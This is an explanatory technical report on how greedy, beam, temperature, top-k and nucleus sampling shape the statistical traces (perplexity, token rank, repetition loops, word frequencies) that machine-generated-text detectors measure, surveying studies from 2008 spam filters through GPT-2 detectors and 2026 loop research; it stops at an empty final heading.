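# How top-k and nucleus sampling change the statistical traces of machine-generated text

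## How a language model chooses its next word, and what a detector can measure

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and most early detection studies used, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. A separate and much simpler procedure, the sampling method (many papers say "decoding strategy"), uses these probabilities to pick one token and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next position, and the cycle repeats until the text ends.

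Machine-text detection means distinguishing a language model's output from human writing. Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of both. Zero-shot detectors skip this training and score a text with a language model's probabilities. The sampling method matters a great deal for both kinds of detector, because it can make the same model produce endless repetition, smooth but bland prose or near-gibberish, each with different word statistics.

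### Picking one token from the distribution

Write $P(x \mid c)$ for the probability of token $x$ after the context $c$, meaning everything that comes before it. Over the whole vocabulary $V$ these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in its own context:

$$P(x_1 \dots x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

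Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, with no randomness. It does not reliably find the most probable text, because a likely first token can lead to a point where no next token is very likely. Suppose token A has probability 0.5 and its most likely follower has probability 0.4, while token B has probability 0.4 and its most likely follower has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a pair with probability 0.20, though the best pair starting with B has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts at once. With a width of $b$, it extends each of its $b$ candidates, compares the total probabilities of the results, and keeps the $b$ most probable.

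Both methods aim for the most probable text, but people don't write that way. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that human writing rarely stays highly probable for many tokens in a row, and they conjecture that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. In their GPT-2 experiment, greedy decoding got stuck repeating a phrase in about 74% of passages.

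Untruncated sampling draws the next token at random, giving each token exactly the probability that the model assigned to it. The tail of this distribution contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together hold a noticeable share of the probability. A token drawn from the tail often makes no sense in context, and it then becomes part of the context for everything after it.

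Temperature changes the shape of the distribution before the draw. With temperature $T$, the new probabilities are

$$P_T(x \mid c) = \frac{P(x \mid c)^{1/T}}{\sum_{v \in V} P(v \mid c)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Values below 1 favour the likely tokens, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as $T$ approaches 0. Values above 1 flatten the distribution, moving probability into the tail. Every token remains possible at any temperature above 0.

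### Cutting off the tail: top-k and nucleus sampling

Truncation sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, the $k$ most probable ones. Setting $k$ to 1 gives greedy decoding again. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, fixes a share of the probability instead. Its kept set $V^{(p)}$ is the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$:

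$$\sum_{x \in V^{(p)}} P(x \mid c) \ge p$$

The rescaling is the same for both. If $K$ is the kept set and $Z$ is the total probability inside it, then

$$P'(x \mid c) = \begin{cases} P(x \mid c)/Z & \text{if } x \in K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad Z = \sum_{v \in K} P(v \mid c)$$

Several sources word the nucleus rule differently. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) describes a set whose cumulative probability is "no greater than" $p$. The formula in *Unsupervised and Distributional Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Gallé, Rozen and colleagues, 2021) uses the same condition, as does *Top-k & Top-p*, a developer guide from the AI company Cohere. The difference is usually a single token, but the "no greater than" wording fails when one token's probability exceeds $p$. For example, in *Truncation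 Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name". If $p$ is 0.95, a set that may not exceed 0.95 must exclude "is" and every token after it in the order, so it is empty. The smallest set reaching at least 0.95 contains only "is". Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which covers a standard software library for running these models, uses the "smallest set" definition, as does the rest of this report.

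### Two contexts, worked through

How much the two rules differ depends on how the probability is spread across the possible next tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts "2 + 2 =", where one answer has nearly all the probability, with "I enjoy eating", where dozens of foods are plausible. The following example works through the arithmetic with made-up numbers for two such contexts, treating each token as a whole word.

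- **Peaked context.** Four words have probabilities 0.90, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The remaining 0.02 is a thin tail of 2,000 words at 0.00001 each.
- **Flat context.** Ten words have 0.08 each and twenty have 0.01 each.

| Rule | Context | Words kept | Probability kept ($Z$) | Probabilities after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, $k=3$ | Peaked | 3 | 0.97 | 0.928, 0.052, 0.021 |
| Top-k, $k=3$ | Flat | 3 | 0.24 | 0.333 each |
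| Nucleus, $p=0.95$ | Peaked | 2 | 0.95 | 0.947, 0.053 |
| Nucleus, $p=0.95$ | Flat | 25 | 0.95 | ten at 0.084, fifteen at 0.011 |

In the peaked context, the two rules have nearly the same effect. Each removes the entire tail and raises the leading word's probability by a few percentage points. Untruncated sampling would draw a tail word once in fifty steps, or about four times in a passage of 200 such steps.

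In the flat context, top-k discards 76% of the probability. Seven words that were exactly as likely as the three it keeps become impossible, and each of those three rises from 8% to 33%. If this happens at many positions, a small group of likely words takes the share that belonged to many others, so top-k sampling with a small $k$ overuses common words. Nucleus sampling changes the probabilities of the ten leading words only slightly and removes only five of the twenty words at 1%.

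Raising $k$ to 40 helps in the flat context, where it keeps all thirty words, but hurts in the peaked one, where it adds 36 words from the tail. Rescaling then makes each of those 36 slightly more likely than it was under the model. This is Holtzman and colleagues' main objection to a fixed $k$. The effect is tiny here because the 36 words together hold under 0.04% of the probability, but it is larger when the tail is thicker.

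Nucleus sampling excludes a word with probability 0.01 in the peaked context but keeps fifteen words with that same probability in the flat one. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* criticizes this behavior. A word can have a probability of almost $1-p$, which is high for a vocabulary of 50,000, and still be excluded because more likely words already add up to $p$. After "My name", the model's less likely continuations "was" and "'s" are good English, but nucleus sampling at 0.95 can never produce them there.

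Temperature changes the probabilities of the same words without ruling any of them out. At $T=0.5$, the twenty less likely words in the flat context fall from 20% of the probability to 3%. At $T=1.3$, the tail in the peaked context grows from 2% to about 21%, and the leading word drops from 90% to 67%. High temperatures produce nonsense so quickly because a small increase for each of the tail's 2,000 words adds up to a large increase for the group.

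People often combine these settings, which can make an experiment's results harder to interpret. Hugging Face uses $k=50$ when neither the user nor the model's own configuration sets a value, so someone who sets only $p=0.95$ may also be limiting nucleus sampling to the 50 most probable tokens. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Truncation Blind Spot* that the library defaults in their main set of generated texts could make the total truncation stricter than the named setting alone. Commercial services may not let users choose these settings at all. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic launched in October 2026, can return an error if it sets temperature, top-p or top-k. Controlled comparisons of sampling methods therefore depend mostly on models that researchers can run themselves.

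### What a detector can read from a finished text

A detector usually has only the text, not the prompt or the original probabilities, so it must rely on what it can count or reconstruct from that text.

Word frequency takes the least computation to measure because it needs no language model. Ippolito and colleagues counted how often each token in GPT-2's vocabulary occurred in a passage and gave those counts to a simple classifier.

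The other main approach runs a language model over the text and compares each token with the model's prediction at that position. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), a tool that colours the words of a text to help readers spot machine writing, takes three measurements this way.

- **Probability** is the value of $P(x \mid c)$ for the token that actually occurs.
- **Rank** is that token's place when the whole vocabulary stands in order of probability, with 1 for the most probable. GLTR colours ranks up to 10 green, up to 100 yellow, up to 1,000 red and everything beyond purple.
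- **Entropy** measures how spread out the prediction is, whatever token follows. The formula is $-\sum_{v} P(v \mid c) \log P(v \mid c)$. The peaked context above has an entropy of 0.60 and the flat one 2.94 (with natural logarithms), about the same as an even choice among 1.8 words and among 19.

Ranking tokens by probability requires a convention for ties. Garcés Arias and colleagues give tied tokens the rank of the last one in their group. All ten leading words in the flat context would then have rank 10, and a rule that keeps ranks 1 to 3 would keep none of them. To keep exactly three, a sampler has to break the tie arbitrarily.

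Perplexity condenses the probabilities of a whole text into one number, how surprising the text is to the model on average:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the text was as hard for the model to predict as an even choice among ten tokens at every step. Four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.08 have a perplexity of 7.7. Replacing the last 0.08 with 0.01 raises it to 12.9, so a single unlikely token can change the perplexity of a short text a lot. Greedy decoding and heavy truncation lower perplexity because they remove these unlikely tokens. Some papers instead report the average log probability, which gives the same information but falls as perplexity rises.

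If the detector had the generating model and the exact prompt, truncation would leave a distinctive trace. Text from top-k sampling would never contain a token ranked below $k$. Text from nucleus sampling would never contain a token if the probabilities of the more likely tokens already added up to $p$. A detector for nucleus sampling would have to check that sum at each position because the rank limit changes with the context. With $p=0.95$, the third-ranked word is impossible in the peaked context, but the twentieth is possible in the flat one.

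Real detectors rarely have both the prompt and the generating model's probabilities. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that a hidden prompt shifts the distribution even when the detector uses the right model. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) mostly assumes access to the generating model's probabilities, and notes that ChatGPT's interface did not provide them at the time. Detectors usually score the text with a different model instead. Garcés Arias and colleagues scored the output of many models with OPT-2.7B and report that other scoring models gave similar results, with correlations of at least 0.88 between any two. This agreement supports using a substitute model for averages over a whole text, but the substitute does not recover the sharp cutoff, because a token just outside the generator's kept set may be well inside the scoring model's.

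### Three meanings of "repetition"

A detector can also look for repeated phrases, and here the literature uses one word for three different traces.

A loop is repetition within a single text. Holtzman and colleagues count one when a phrase of at least two tokens occurs at least three times at the end of a passage. Garcés Arias and colleagues use a smoother measure, n-gram diversity, where an n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. They divide the number of different n-grams by the total number, for runs of two, three and four tokens, then multiply the three fractions together and multiply the result by 100. A text with no repeated pair of tokens scores 100. A three-token phrase written ten times in a row scores about 0.12.

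Vocabulary concentration means that common words take a larger share of the text than they do in human writing, which can happen without any phrase being repeated. Simpson's index measures it as the chance that two tokens drawn at random from a text are the same. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) uses this index among several other measures. A detector for concentration needs a human baseline, because human writing also uses some words more often than others and only the proportions differ.

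Gallé and colleagues studied phrases that recur across many texts. Each machine-written document reads normally on its own, and the overall word frequencies look human. But when the researchers pooled thousands of documents, phrases such as "in the latter part of the" appeared more often in the machine-written ones than in human writing, a difference that can't be found by inspecting a single document.

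A sampling method can remove one statistical trace and leave the others. Untruncated sampling mostly avoids loops and produces word frequencies close to those of human text, but Gallé and colleagues found many more long recurring phrases in its output than in human text.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Studies of detectors report success in two main ways. One is accuracy, the share of texts that the detector labels correctly. Accuracy requires a threshold, the score above which a text counts as machine-written, and it depends on the proportion of texts that are machine-written. If half are, random guessing gives about 50% accuracy. If only 10 in 1,000 are, a detector that labels every text human is 99% accurate, even though it finds none of the machine-written ones.

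AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without choosing a single threshold. The curve plots the share of machine texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random machine text scores as more machine-like than a random human text. Suppose three machine texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three human texts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The machine text scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Accuracy on the same six texts depends on the threshold, and is 4/6 at 0.5 and 5/6 at 0.35.

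Which text is easier to detect can depend on whether detection is measured by accuracy or AUROC. In experiments by Ippolito and colleagues, a classifier built on the language model BERT was slightly more accurate on nucleus-sampled text than on untruncated text (0.81 against 0.79), but its AUROC was lower (0.89 against 0.92). A detector with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 texts are machine-written, and a detector catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the 990 human ones, about 50 of the 59 texts it flags are human-written.

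An AUROC of 0.5 means that the scores rank human and machine texts no better than chance. Below 0.5, human texts tend to score as more machine-like than machine texts. When Mitchell and colleagues used average entropy as a detector, its AUROC was 0.57 on news articles but 0.38 on stories written to prompts, a mild reversal. Dubois and colleagues found an extreme reversal with Binoculars, a zero-shot detector that compares the predictions of two language models. Its AUROC was 0.97 on text from nucleus sampling at $p=0.9$ and 0.002 on text sampled at a temperature of 1.3.

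A value of 0.002 means the detector separated the two groups almost perfectly but had them the wrong way round, because the high-temperature text was far more surprising than human writing. Flipping its scores would correct the results for that setting but ruin them for nucleus sampling, and someone holding an unknown text does not know which setting produced it. For a similar reversal under a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens already used, Dubois and colleagues suggest adding a second threshold, so that a text can also be flagged as machine-generated for being too surprising.

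## Repetition loops in GPT-2 text: the 2019 experiment behind nucleus sampling

Loops are the easiest trace to recognise, and they were the main problem that nucleus sampling was meant to solve. Holtzman and colleagues were puzzled that GPT-2 gave reasonable probabilities to ordinary sentences, yet the long texts to which it assigned the highest probabilities were dull and repetitive. They measured how often repetition occurred under nine decoding methods, and how far each method's output differed from human writing in other ways.

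### Nine ways of decoding one model

Holtzman et al. prompted GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) with the opening paragraphs of web documents held out from its training data, limited to 40 tokens each. The model wrote 5,000 continuations per decoding method, stopping at 200 tokens or earlier if it ended the document. A text counted as repetitive only if it was still looping when it ended.

The table lists results for eight of the nine methods, from most loops to fewest. The perplexity column uses GPT-2 Large's own probabilities.

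| Text | Ends in a loop | Perplexity | Zipf coefficient | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Top-k, $k=40$, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Top-k, $k=40$ | 0.78% | 6.88 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Temperature 0.9, no truncation | 0.66% | 10.25 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Nucleus, $p=0.95$ | 0.36% | 13.13 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
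| Top-k, $k=640$ | 0.28% | 13.82 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Untruncated sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| **Human writing** | 0.28% | 12.38 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

Out of 5,000 texts, greedy decoding produced 3,683 loops, top-k sampling with $k=40$ produced 39, nucleus sampling 18 and human writers 14. Beam search produced fewer loops than greedy decoding mainly because its texts were shorter. With widths of 64 or more, GPT-2 Large tended to stop right after the prompt, too early for a loop to form.

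Loops are therefore a sign of greedy or nearly greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 made top-k sampling loop eleven times as often, and Holtzman and colleagues found that every sampling method became repetitive when they set its parameter low enough. But ordinary top-k sampling had removed most loops before nucleus sampling existed.

A detector that looked only for loops would therefore have been nearly useless against either kind of truncated sampling. For a yes-or-no feature, AUROC equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the feature's rates in machine and human text, because tied pairs count as half. The rates in the table give an AUROC of 0.87 for greedy decoding, 0.64 for beam search and 0.54 for top-k at temperature 0.7. Plain top-k at 40 and nucleus sampling both give 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

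### What separated top-k from nucleus text

Top-k and nucleus sampling differ more in perplexity. Human text scored 12.38 and nucleus text 13.13, while top-k text at $k=40$ scored only 6.88. Setting $k$ to 40 made the text much more predictable than human writing but did not make it loop.

Self-BLEU measures how alike the texts in a collection are, and a higher score means less variety. It uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the words and short phrases one text shares with reference texts. Holtzman and colleagues took 1,000 texts per method and compared each with the other 4,999 in its collection. Top-k sampling with k = 40 scored 0.39, nucleus sampling scored 0.32, and human writing scored 0.31.

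The Zipf coefficient describes how quickly word frequency falls from the most common word to the rarest. By Zipf's law, the word of rank $r$ has a frequency roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{r^{s}}$$

where $s$ is the coefficient. At $s=1$ the tenth most common word occurs a tenth as often as the first, and at $s=0.93$ a little more often than that. A higher value thus means that common words take a larger share. This measure separates greedy decoding (1.00) from human writing (0.93), but top-k and nucleus sampling differ by only 0.01. It is also a coarse measure. Untruncated sampling matched the human coefficient exactly, though a plot of the full distribution showed that it slightly overused rare words.

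Some of the difference between the two methods comes from the settings compared, $k=40$ and $p=0.95$. Top-k with $k=640$ looped exactly as often as human writers and had a perplexity of 13.82 and a Self-BLEU of 0.32, all close to the nucleus figures. Holtzman and colleagues object that these averages hide how widely text from such a large $k$ varies in likelihood and how often it is incoherent.

"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" also reports human ratings of 200 texts per method, with 20 raters for each text. It combines the ratings with the model's probabilities in a score called HUSE, which measures how badly a classifier does at telling human from machine text using only those two features. A higher score is better for the generator. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, top-k at 640 scored 0.94, and top-k at 40 scored 0.19. These scores are for softened versions of the methods, with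 a tenth of the original distribution mixed back in. Without this change, both methods scored nearly 0, because truncation gives most tokens a probability of exactly zero. The near-zero scores are more relevant to a detector that knows the generator's probabilities.

### Why a loop feeds itself

Holtzman and colleagues repeated phrases in the context and measured the probability that GPT-2 gave to the next repetition. For the vast majority of phrases they tried, this probability rose with each repetition, whatever the phrase's length and also when the phrase was made of random tokens.

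A hypothetical ten-token phrase shows why the decoding method then matters so much. If each token has a probability of 0.90 given the tokens before it, untruncated sampling reproduces the whole phrase only 35% of the time, so the text usually moves on. After a few more repetitions, each token's probability might reach 0.99, and sampling would then reproduce the phrase 90% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it repeats the phrase as soon as each of its tokens ranks first, and every repetition raises their probabilities further.

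Nucleus sampling behaves like greedy decoding inside a well-established loop. Once each token of the repeated phrase has a probability of at least $p$, nucleus sampling keeps only that token. If each token has a probability of 0.96 and $p=0.95$, the phrase is certain to repeat, whereas top-k sampling with $k=40$ would still break out about a third of the time on each repetition. The low loop rate of nucleus sampling must therefore come from rarely reaching such high probabilities. In one of the published examples, only untruncated and nucleus sampling escaped a loop that trapped the other methods.

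*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measured the same effect for whole sentences and found it stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, which greedy decoding tends to produce. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined attention, the part of the network that weighs earlier tokens when predicting the next one. In the models examined, most of the weight went to the first few tokens and about the last 128. When those recent tokens are repetitions, the prediction depends more and more on repeated text.

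Models may learn to loop even when loops are rare in their training data. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained small models on an artificial path-finding task in which one training example in a thousand was an endless loop. This barely changed the models' predictions early in a text, but once a loop had begun, the probability of continuing it climbed towards 1.

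### Human language or the training objective?

Holtzman and colleagues argue that maximising probability is the wrong goal for open-ended writing, however good the model. GPT-2 gave human writing a much lower probability per token than it gave the repetitive output of beam search, so the repetition was not just a failure to find better text. They conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious. If so, larger models trained in the same way are unlikely to solve the problem.

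Always choosing the most likely outcome can produce repetition even when the probabilities are known exactly. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, even though a typical sequence has about 40 tails.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, put most of the blame on the training objective instead. Standard training raises the probability of the correct next token in human text. It pays little attention to which token ranks first, and it never trains the model on sequences of its own output, where small errors can accumulate. They regarded top-k and nucleus sampling as patches over probabilities that were simply wrong. Their alternative adds a penalty to the usual loss:

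$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(x_t \mid c) \; - \; \alpha \sum_{v \in C} \log\bigl(1 - P(v \mid c)\bigr)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second, $C$ contains the tokens that have already appeared in the passage, except the correct next one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss grows as the model gives more probability to the tokens in $C$. In a second stage of 1,500 training steps, the model generates its own continuations and the loss penalises tokens that belong to repeated phrases.

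They tested this by having a model trained on Wikipedia articles continue 50-word prompts by 100 words. They measured the share of four-word sequences that repeat an earlier one in the same continuation, so these percentages are not comparable with the loop rates above. The last column gives the results after both stages of the new training.

| Decoding | Repeated runs, standard training | Distinct words used | Repeated runs, unlikelihood training |
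|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 44.2% | 10,800 | 5.8% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 52.3% | 9,500 | 1.3% |
| Top-k, $k=3$ | 9.9% | 14,700 | 0.87% |
| Nucleus, $p=0.3$ | 27.3% | 13,600 | 0.41% |
| Top-k, $k=50$ | 1.65% | 21,900 | 0.09% |
| Nucleus, $p=0.9$ | 1.54% | 26,900 | 0.07% |
| **Human writing** | 0.6% | 19,800 | 0.6% |

The standard-training columns support the conclusion from GPT-2. At ordinary settings, top-k and nucleus sampling produced almost equally repetitive text, but the vocabularies differed by about 5,000 words. Nucleus sampling at $p=0.3$ was far more repetitive than top-k with $k=3$, so it is not inherently better at avoiding repetition.

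The new training also reduced repetition in GPT-2. Fine-tuning the medium-sized model with the sequence penalty cut repeated runs under greedy decoding from 50.6% to 4.2%. Fine-tuning it on the same Wikipedia text with the standard loss cut them only to 46.0%, so the new data alone does not explain the improvement.

I don't think this settles the dispute in favour of Welleck and colleagues, however. The penalty changed which text the models rated most probable, but it did not make them better at predicting human text, and the Wikipedia model's perplexity rose slightly, from 25.64 to 26.72. One of the researchers' observations can also be read another way. The model's first-choice predictions on human text had appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, against 49% for the actual next words. But a perfect forecaster would show the same kind of gap on a coin that lands heads 60% of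 the time, because it would predict heads every time.

In the last column, the new training combined with ordinary sampling reduced repetition to about 0.1%, well below the human rate of 0.6%. Text that repeats four-word phrases this rarely also differs measurably from human writing, and a detector could use that difference.

Researchers still disagree about what causes repetition loops. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, describes two explanations. The first is repetition in the training data. The best evidence for it is a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on more and less repetitive data and found that more repetitive data led to more repetitive output. The second is the trained network itself, for example components that copy earlier text.

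Vera Zúñiga started from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly gave a model only the last two tokens, adding its most probable next token each time. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the starts ended with a single token repeating forever, against 5% in GPT-Neo-125M, a model of similar size trained on the same data. So training data and model size do not fully determine how often this happens. The evidence is limited because the effect largely disappears when the model sees more than a few tokens, and the test did not involve ordinary text generation.

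### Loops in current models

Pipis and colleagues found that loops are still common in open reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They gave the models competition math problems and counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses, and a 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. QwQ-32B looped in 4%, while a small model trained on its output looped in 30%. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops. Several instruction-tuned models that don't write out long reasoning rarely looped.

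They attribute the loops to imperfect learning. Suppose the training data moves forward with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3, but the model has not learned which of five ways forward is right. It gives each of the five a probability of 0.14, so returning to the start becomes its most probable choice. Greedy decoding then returns every time, whereas under the true distribution it would always move forward. This explanation fits the finding that smaller models loop more. That finding also partly qualifies Holtzman and colleagues' pessimism about scale, since larger models looped considerably less, although they still looped.

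Loop rates also depend heavily on the task. Duan and colleagues built a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and large logic puzzles. With top-k and nucleus truncation and a mild repetition penalty, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model looped on 92% of them at temperature 0.1, 62% at 0.6 and 19% at 1.0. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two closed models from 2025, looped on about 7% of the set and on none of the problems from two ordinary benchmarks. Some of the loops over digits may be correct answers. One sample problem asks for 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999, so every decimal place is zero.

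Nucleus sampling does not prevent loops in 2026 models either. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested four models from Google's open Gemma 4 family with $p=0.95$, $k=64$ and a temperature of 0.7. On a final set of prompts, 46 of 384 responses looped. All 46 came from four requests for long lists, such as every constellation, that reworded prompts already known to cause loops. Two new prompts, for the US states and the chemical elements, produced no loops in 128 responses. The temperature may have contributed. If one token has a probability of 0.90 and one other token has the rest, a temperature of 0.7 raises the first to about 0.96, and nucleus sampling at 0.95 then keeps only that token.

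Some of these failures would not count as loops under the 2019 definition. When the smallest Gemma model listed the 88 constellations, its first 47 entries were mostly correct, and in one case every entry from 48 to 88 was "Volans". The number changes on each line, so no phrase repeats exactly. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore added a rule for consecutive lines that match once the numbering is removed. But when Pipis and colleagues lowered their threshold to ten tokens repeated ten times, QwQ-32B's loop rate rose from 4% to 49%, and nearly all the additional cases they inspected were harmless reuse of mathematical expressions.

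These rates come mostly from mathematics, puzzles and long lists, which are unlike the news stories and essays that detectors usually score. For ordinary prose sampled at normal settings, a detector has to rely on predictability and word choice, which the first GPT-2 detectors measured.

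## The first GPT-2 detectors: counting words and ranking them

Researchers were counting words to detect machine-written text before GPT-2. In the 2000s, spammers filled websites with generated text to raise their search rankings. Lavergne, Urvoy and Yvon (2008), in *Detecting Fake Content with Relative Entropy Scoring*, noted that simple statistics catch the crudest of these fakes, and tried to detect the harder ones that came from statistical language models. A longer article, *Filtering artificial texts with statistical machine learning techniques* (2010), measured where the simple statistics stopped working.

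### Spam that passed a word count

The simplest classifier in the 2010 article reduced each text to about a dozen numbers without using a language model. These included the average lengths of words and sentences, the share of grammatical words like "the" and "of", the ratio of total words to distinct words, the fit to Zipf's law, and Simpson's index. A decision tree, which is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about these numbers, then labelled the text natural or fake.

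Lavergne and colleagues tested it on batches of 2,000 to 10,000 words. They report the F-measure, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged texts that are fake, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The F-measure was at least 0.96 for real text stuffed with spam keywords and 0.78 to 0.84 for patchworks of five- or ten-word snippets. It was only 0.23 to 0.31 for text from n-gram models, which pick each word according to how often it followed the previous word, or the previous few words, in a training collection.

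The n-gram models escaped detection because their word frequencies roughly match those of real text. If a generator draws each word in proportion to how often it follows the previous one in real text, then over thousands of words it will use single words and word pairs at about their natural rates. Any statistic that depends only on word frequencies will have about the same value as in human text, even if the sentences are nonsense.

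A second detector flagged texts that had high perplexity under its own n-gram model, on the assumption that fake text is *less* predictable than real writing. This worked on generators that used one previous word as context (0.83 to 0.97) but not on those that used two (0.20 to 0.60).

The method they proposed instead looks for words that depend strongly on something further back. Let $h$ be the words before $w$, and $h'$ the same words without the first one. The score is

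$$\text{PKL}(h, w) = P(w \mid h) \log \frac{P(w \mid h)}{P(w \mid h')}$$

Their example is "bed and", which "breakfast" almost always follows. Suppose "breakfast" has a probability of 0.8 after "bed and" but 0.0001 after "and" alone. Its score is $0.8 \times \ln 8000$, or about 7.2. If "the" has a probability of 0.02 after "bed and" and 0.08 after "and", its score is about −0.03. The penalty for writing "bed and the" is the gap between that score and the best available one, about 7.2, and the detector averages these penalties over all the word sequences in a text. With four-word sequences from Google's trillion-word web collection, the F-measure on 2,000-word texts from a Wikipedia-trained generator rose to 0.98 when the generator looked back two words, but was 0.62 when it looked back three. The detector had to look back further than the generator, which stopped being practical once generators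 could use hundreds of words of context.

### OpenAI's baseline: weighted word counts

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 and also published samples of its output for researchers who wanted to build detectors. The collection has 250,000 documents from WebText, the web pages GPT-2 was trained on, and both untruncated and top-k samples ($k=40$) from each of four model sizes.

Clark, Radford and Wu, of OpenAI, supplied a first detector with the data. It counts single words and pairs of adjacent words, then weights each count by how rare the word or pair is across documents, a scheme known as TF-IDF. One common version of the weight is

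$$1 + \ln\frac{1+N}{1+n_w}$$

where $N$ is the number of documents and $n_w$ the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 documents, a word that appears in all of them gets a weight of 1, and a word that appears in nine gets about 5.6. Logistic regression then turns the weighted counts $x_j$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{machine}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j a_j x_j)}}$$

Training sets the numbers $a_j$ and $b$. A positive $a_j$ means the word is a sign of machine text, and a negative $a_j$ means it is a sign of human text. The classifier uses no information about word order beyond adjacent pairs, and none about GPT-2's probabilities.

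Half the test texts were human, so guessing would give 50%.

| GPT-2 model | Accuracy, untruncated | Accuracy, top-k ($k=40$) |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million parameters | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 345 million | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 762 million | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1,542 million | 74.3% | 92.7% |

(OpenAI's later documents give these models slightly different sizes: 124, 355 and 774 million, and 1.5 billion.)

The first column falls much faster than the second. A larger model matches the word frequencies of real text more closely, and so do its untruncated samples. Truncation at 40 tokens adds a distortion that a better model doesn't remove. Even a perfect model of English would overuse common words if the sampler limited it to the 40 most likely tokens at each step.

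Clark and colleagues found that top-k text had too many pronouns and too few proper nouns, which is part of this distortion. Truncation can cause this without repeating any phrase. In a hypothetical case, "He" has a 6% probability at the start of a sentence, and thousands of surnames share 20%, but none is among the top 40 tokens. If those 40 tokens hold 75% of the probability, truncation raises "He" to 8% and cuts all those surnames to zero.

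The baseline's accuracy was roughly 15 points lower on documents of 500 characters, about the length of a long paragraph. It also fell from 92.7% to 70.2% on top-k text from a GPT-2 model that OpenAI had trained further on Amazon reviews, though about half of that drop occurred because the reviews were shorter.

### A threshold on probability

Clark and colleagues also tried a zero-shot detector, which compares a text's total log probability under a GPT-2 model with a threshold. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, puts its accuracy on top-k text at 83% to 85%, while the notes by Clark and colleagues give 81.8%. By both figures, it did worse than counting words. A bigger scoring model did not help much, and the smallest GPT-2 recognised the largest model's top-k text as well as the largest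 did.

Whether a detector should flag text above or below a probability threshold also depends on the sampling method. Top-k text was more probable than human text, while untruncated text was less probable. Holtzman and colleagues found the same order when they measured perplexity. A detector that flags unusually predictable text will therefore catch top-k samples but miss most untruncated ones.

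This may also explain why Gehrmann and colleagues found that their GPT-2 text differed from human writing in the opposite direction to the spam in the 2008 work. They took this as a sign that language models had improved, but that is probably only part of the explanation, since the same GPT-2 model can err in either direction. The n-gram generators sampled without truncation, whereas the GPT-2 samples came from top-k sampling or a low temperature.

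### The RoBERTa classifier and its transfer figure

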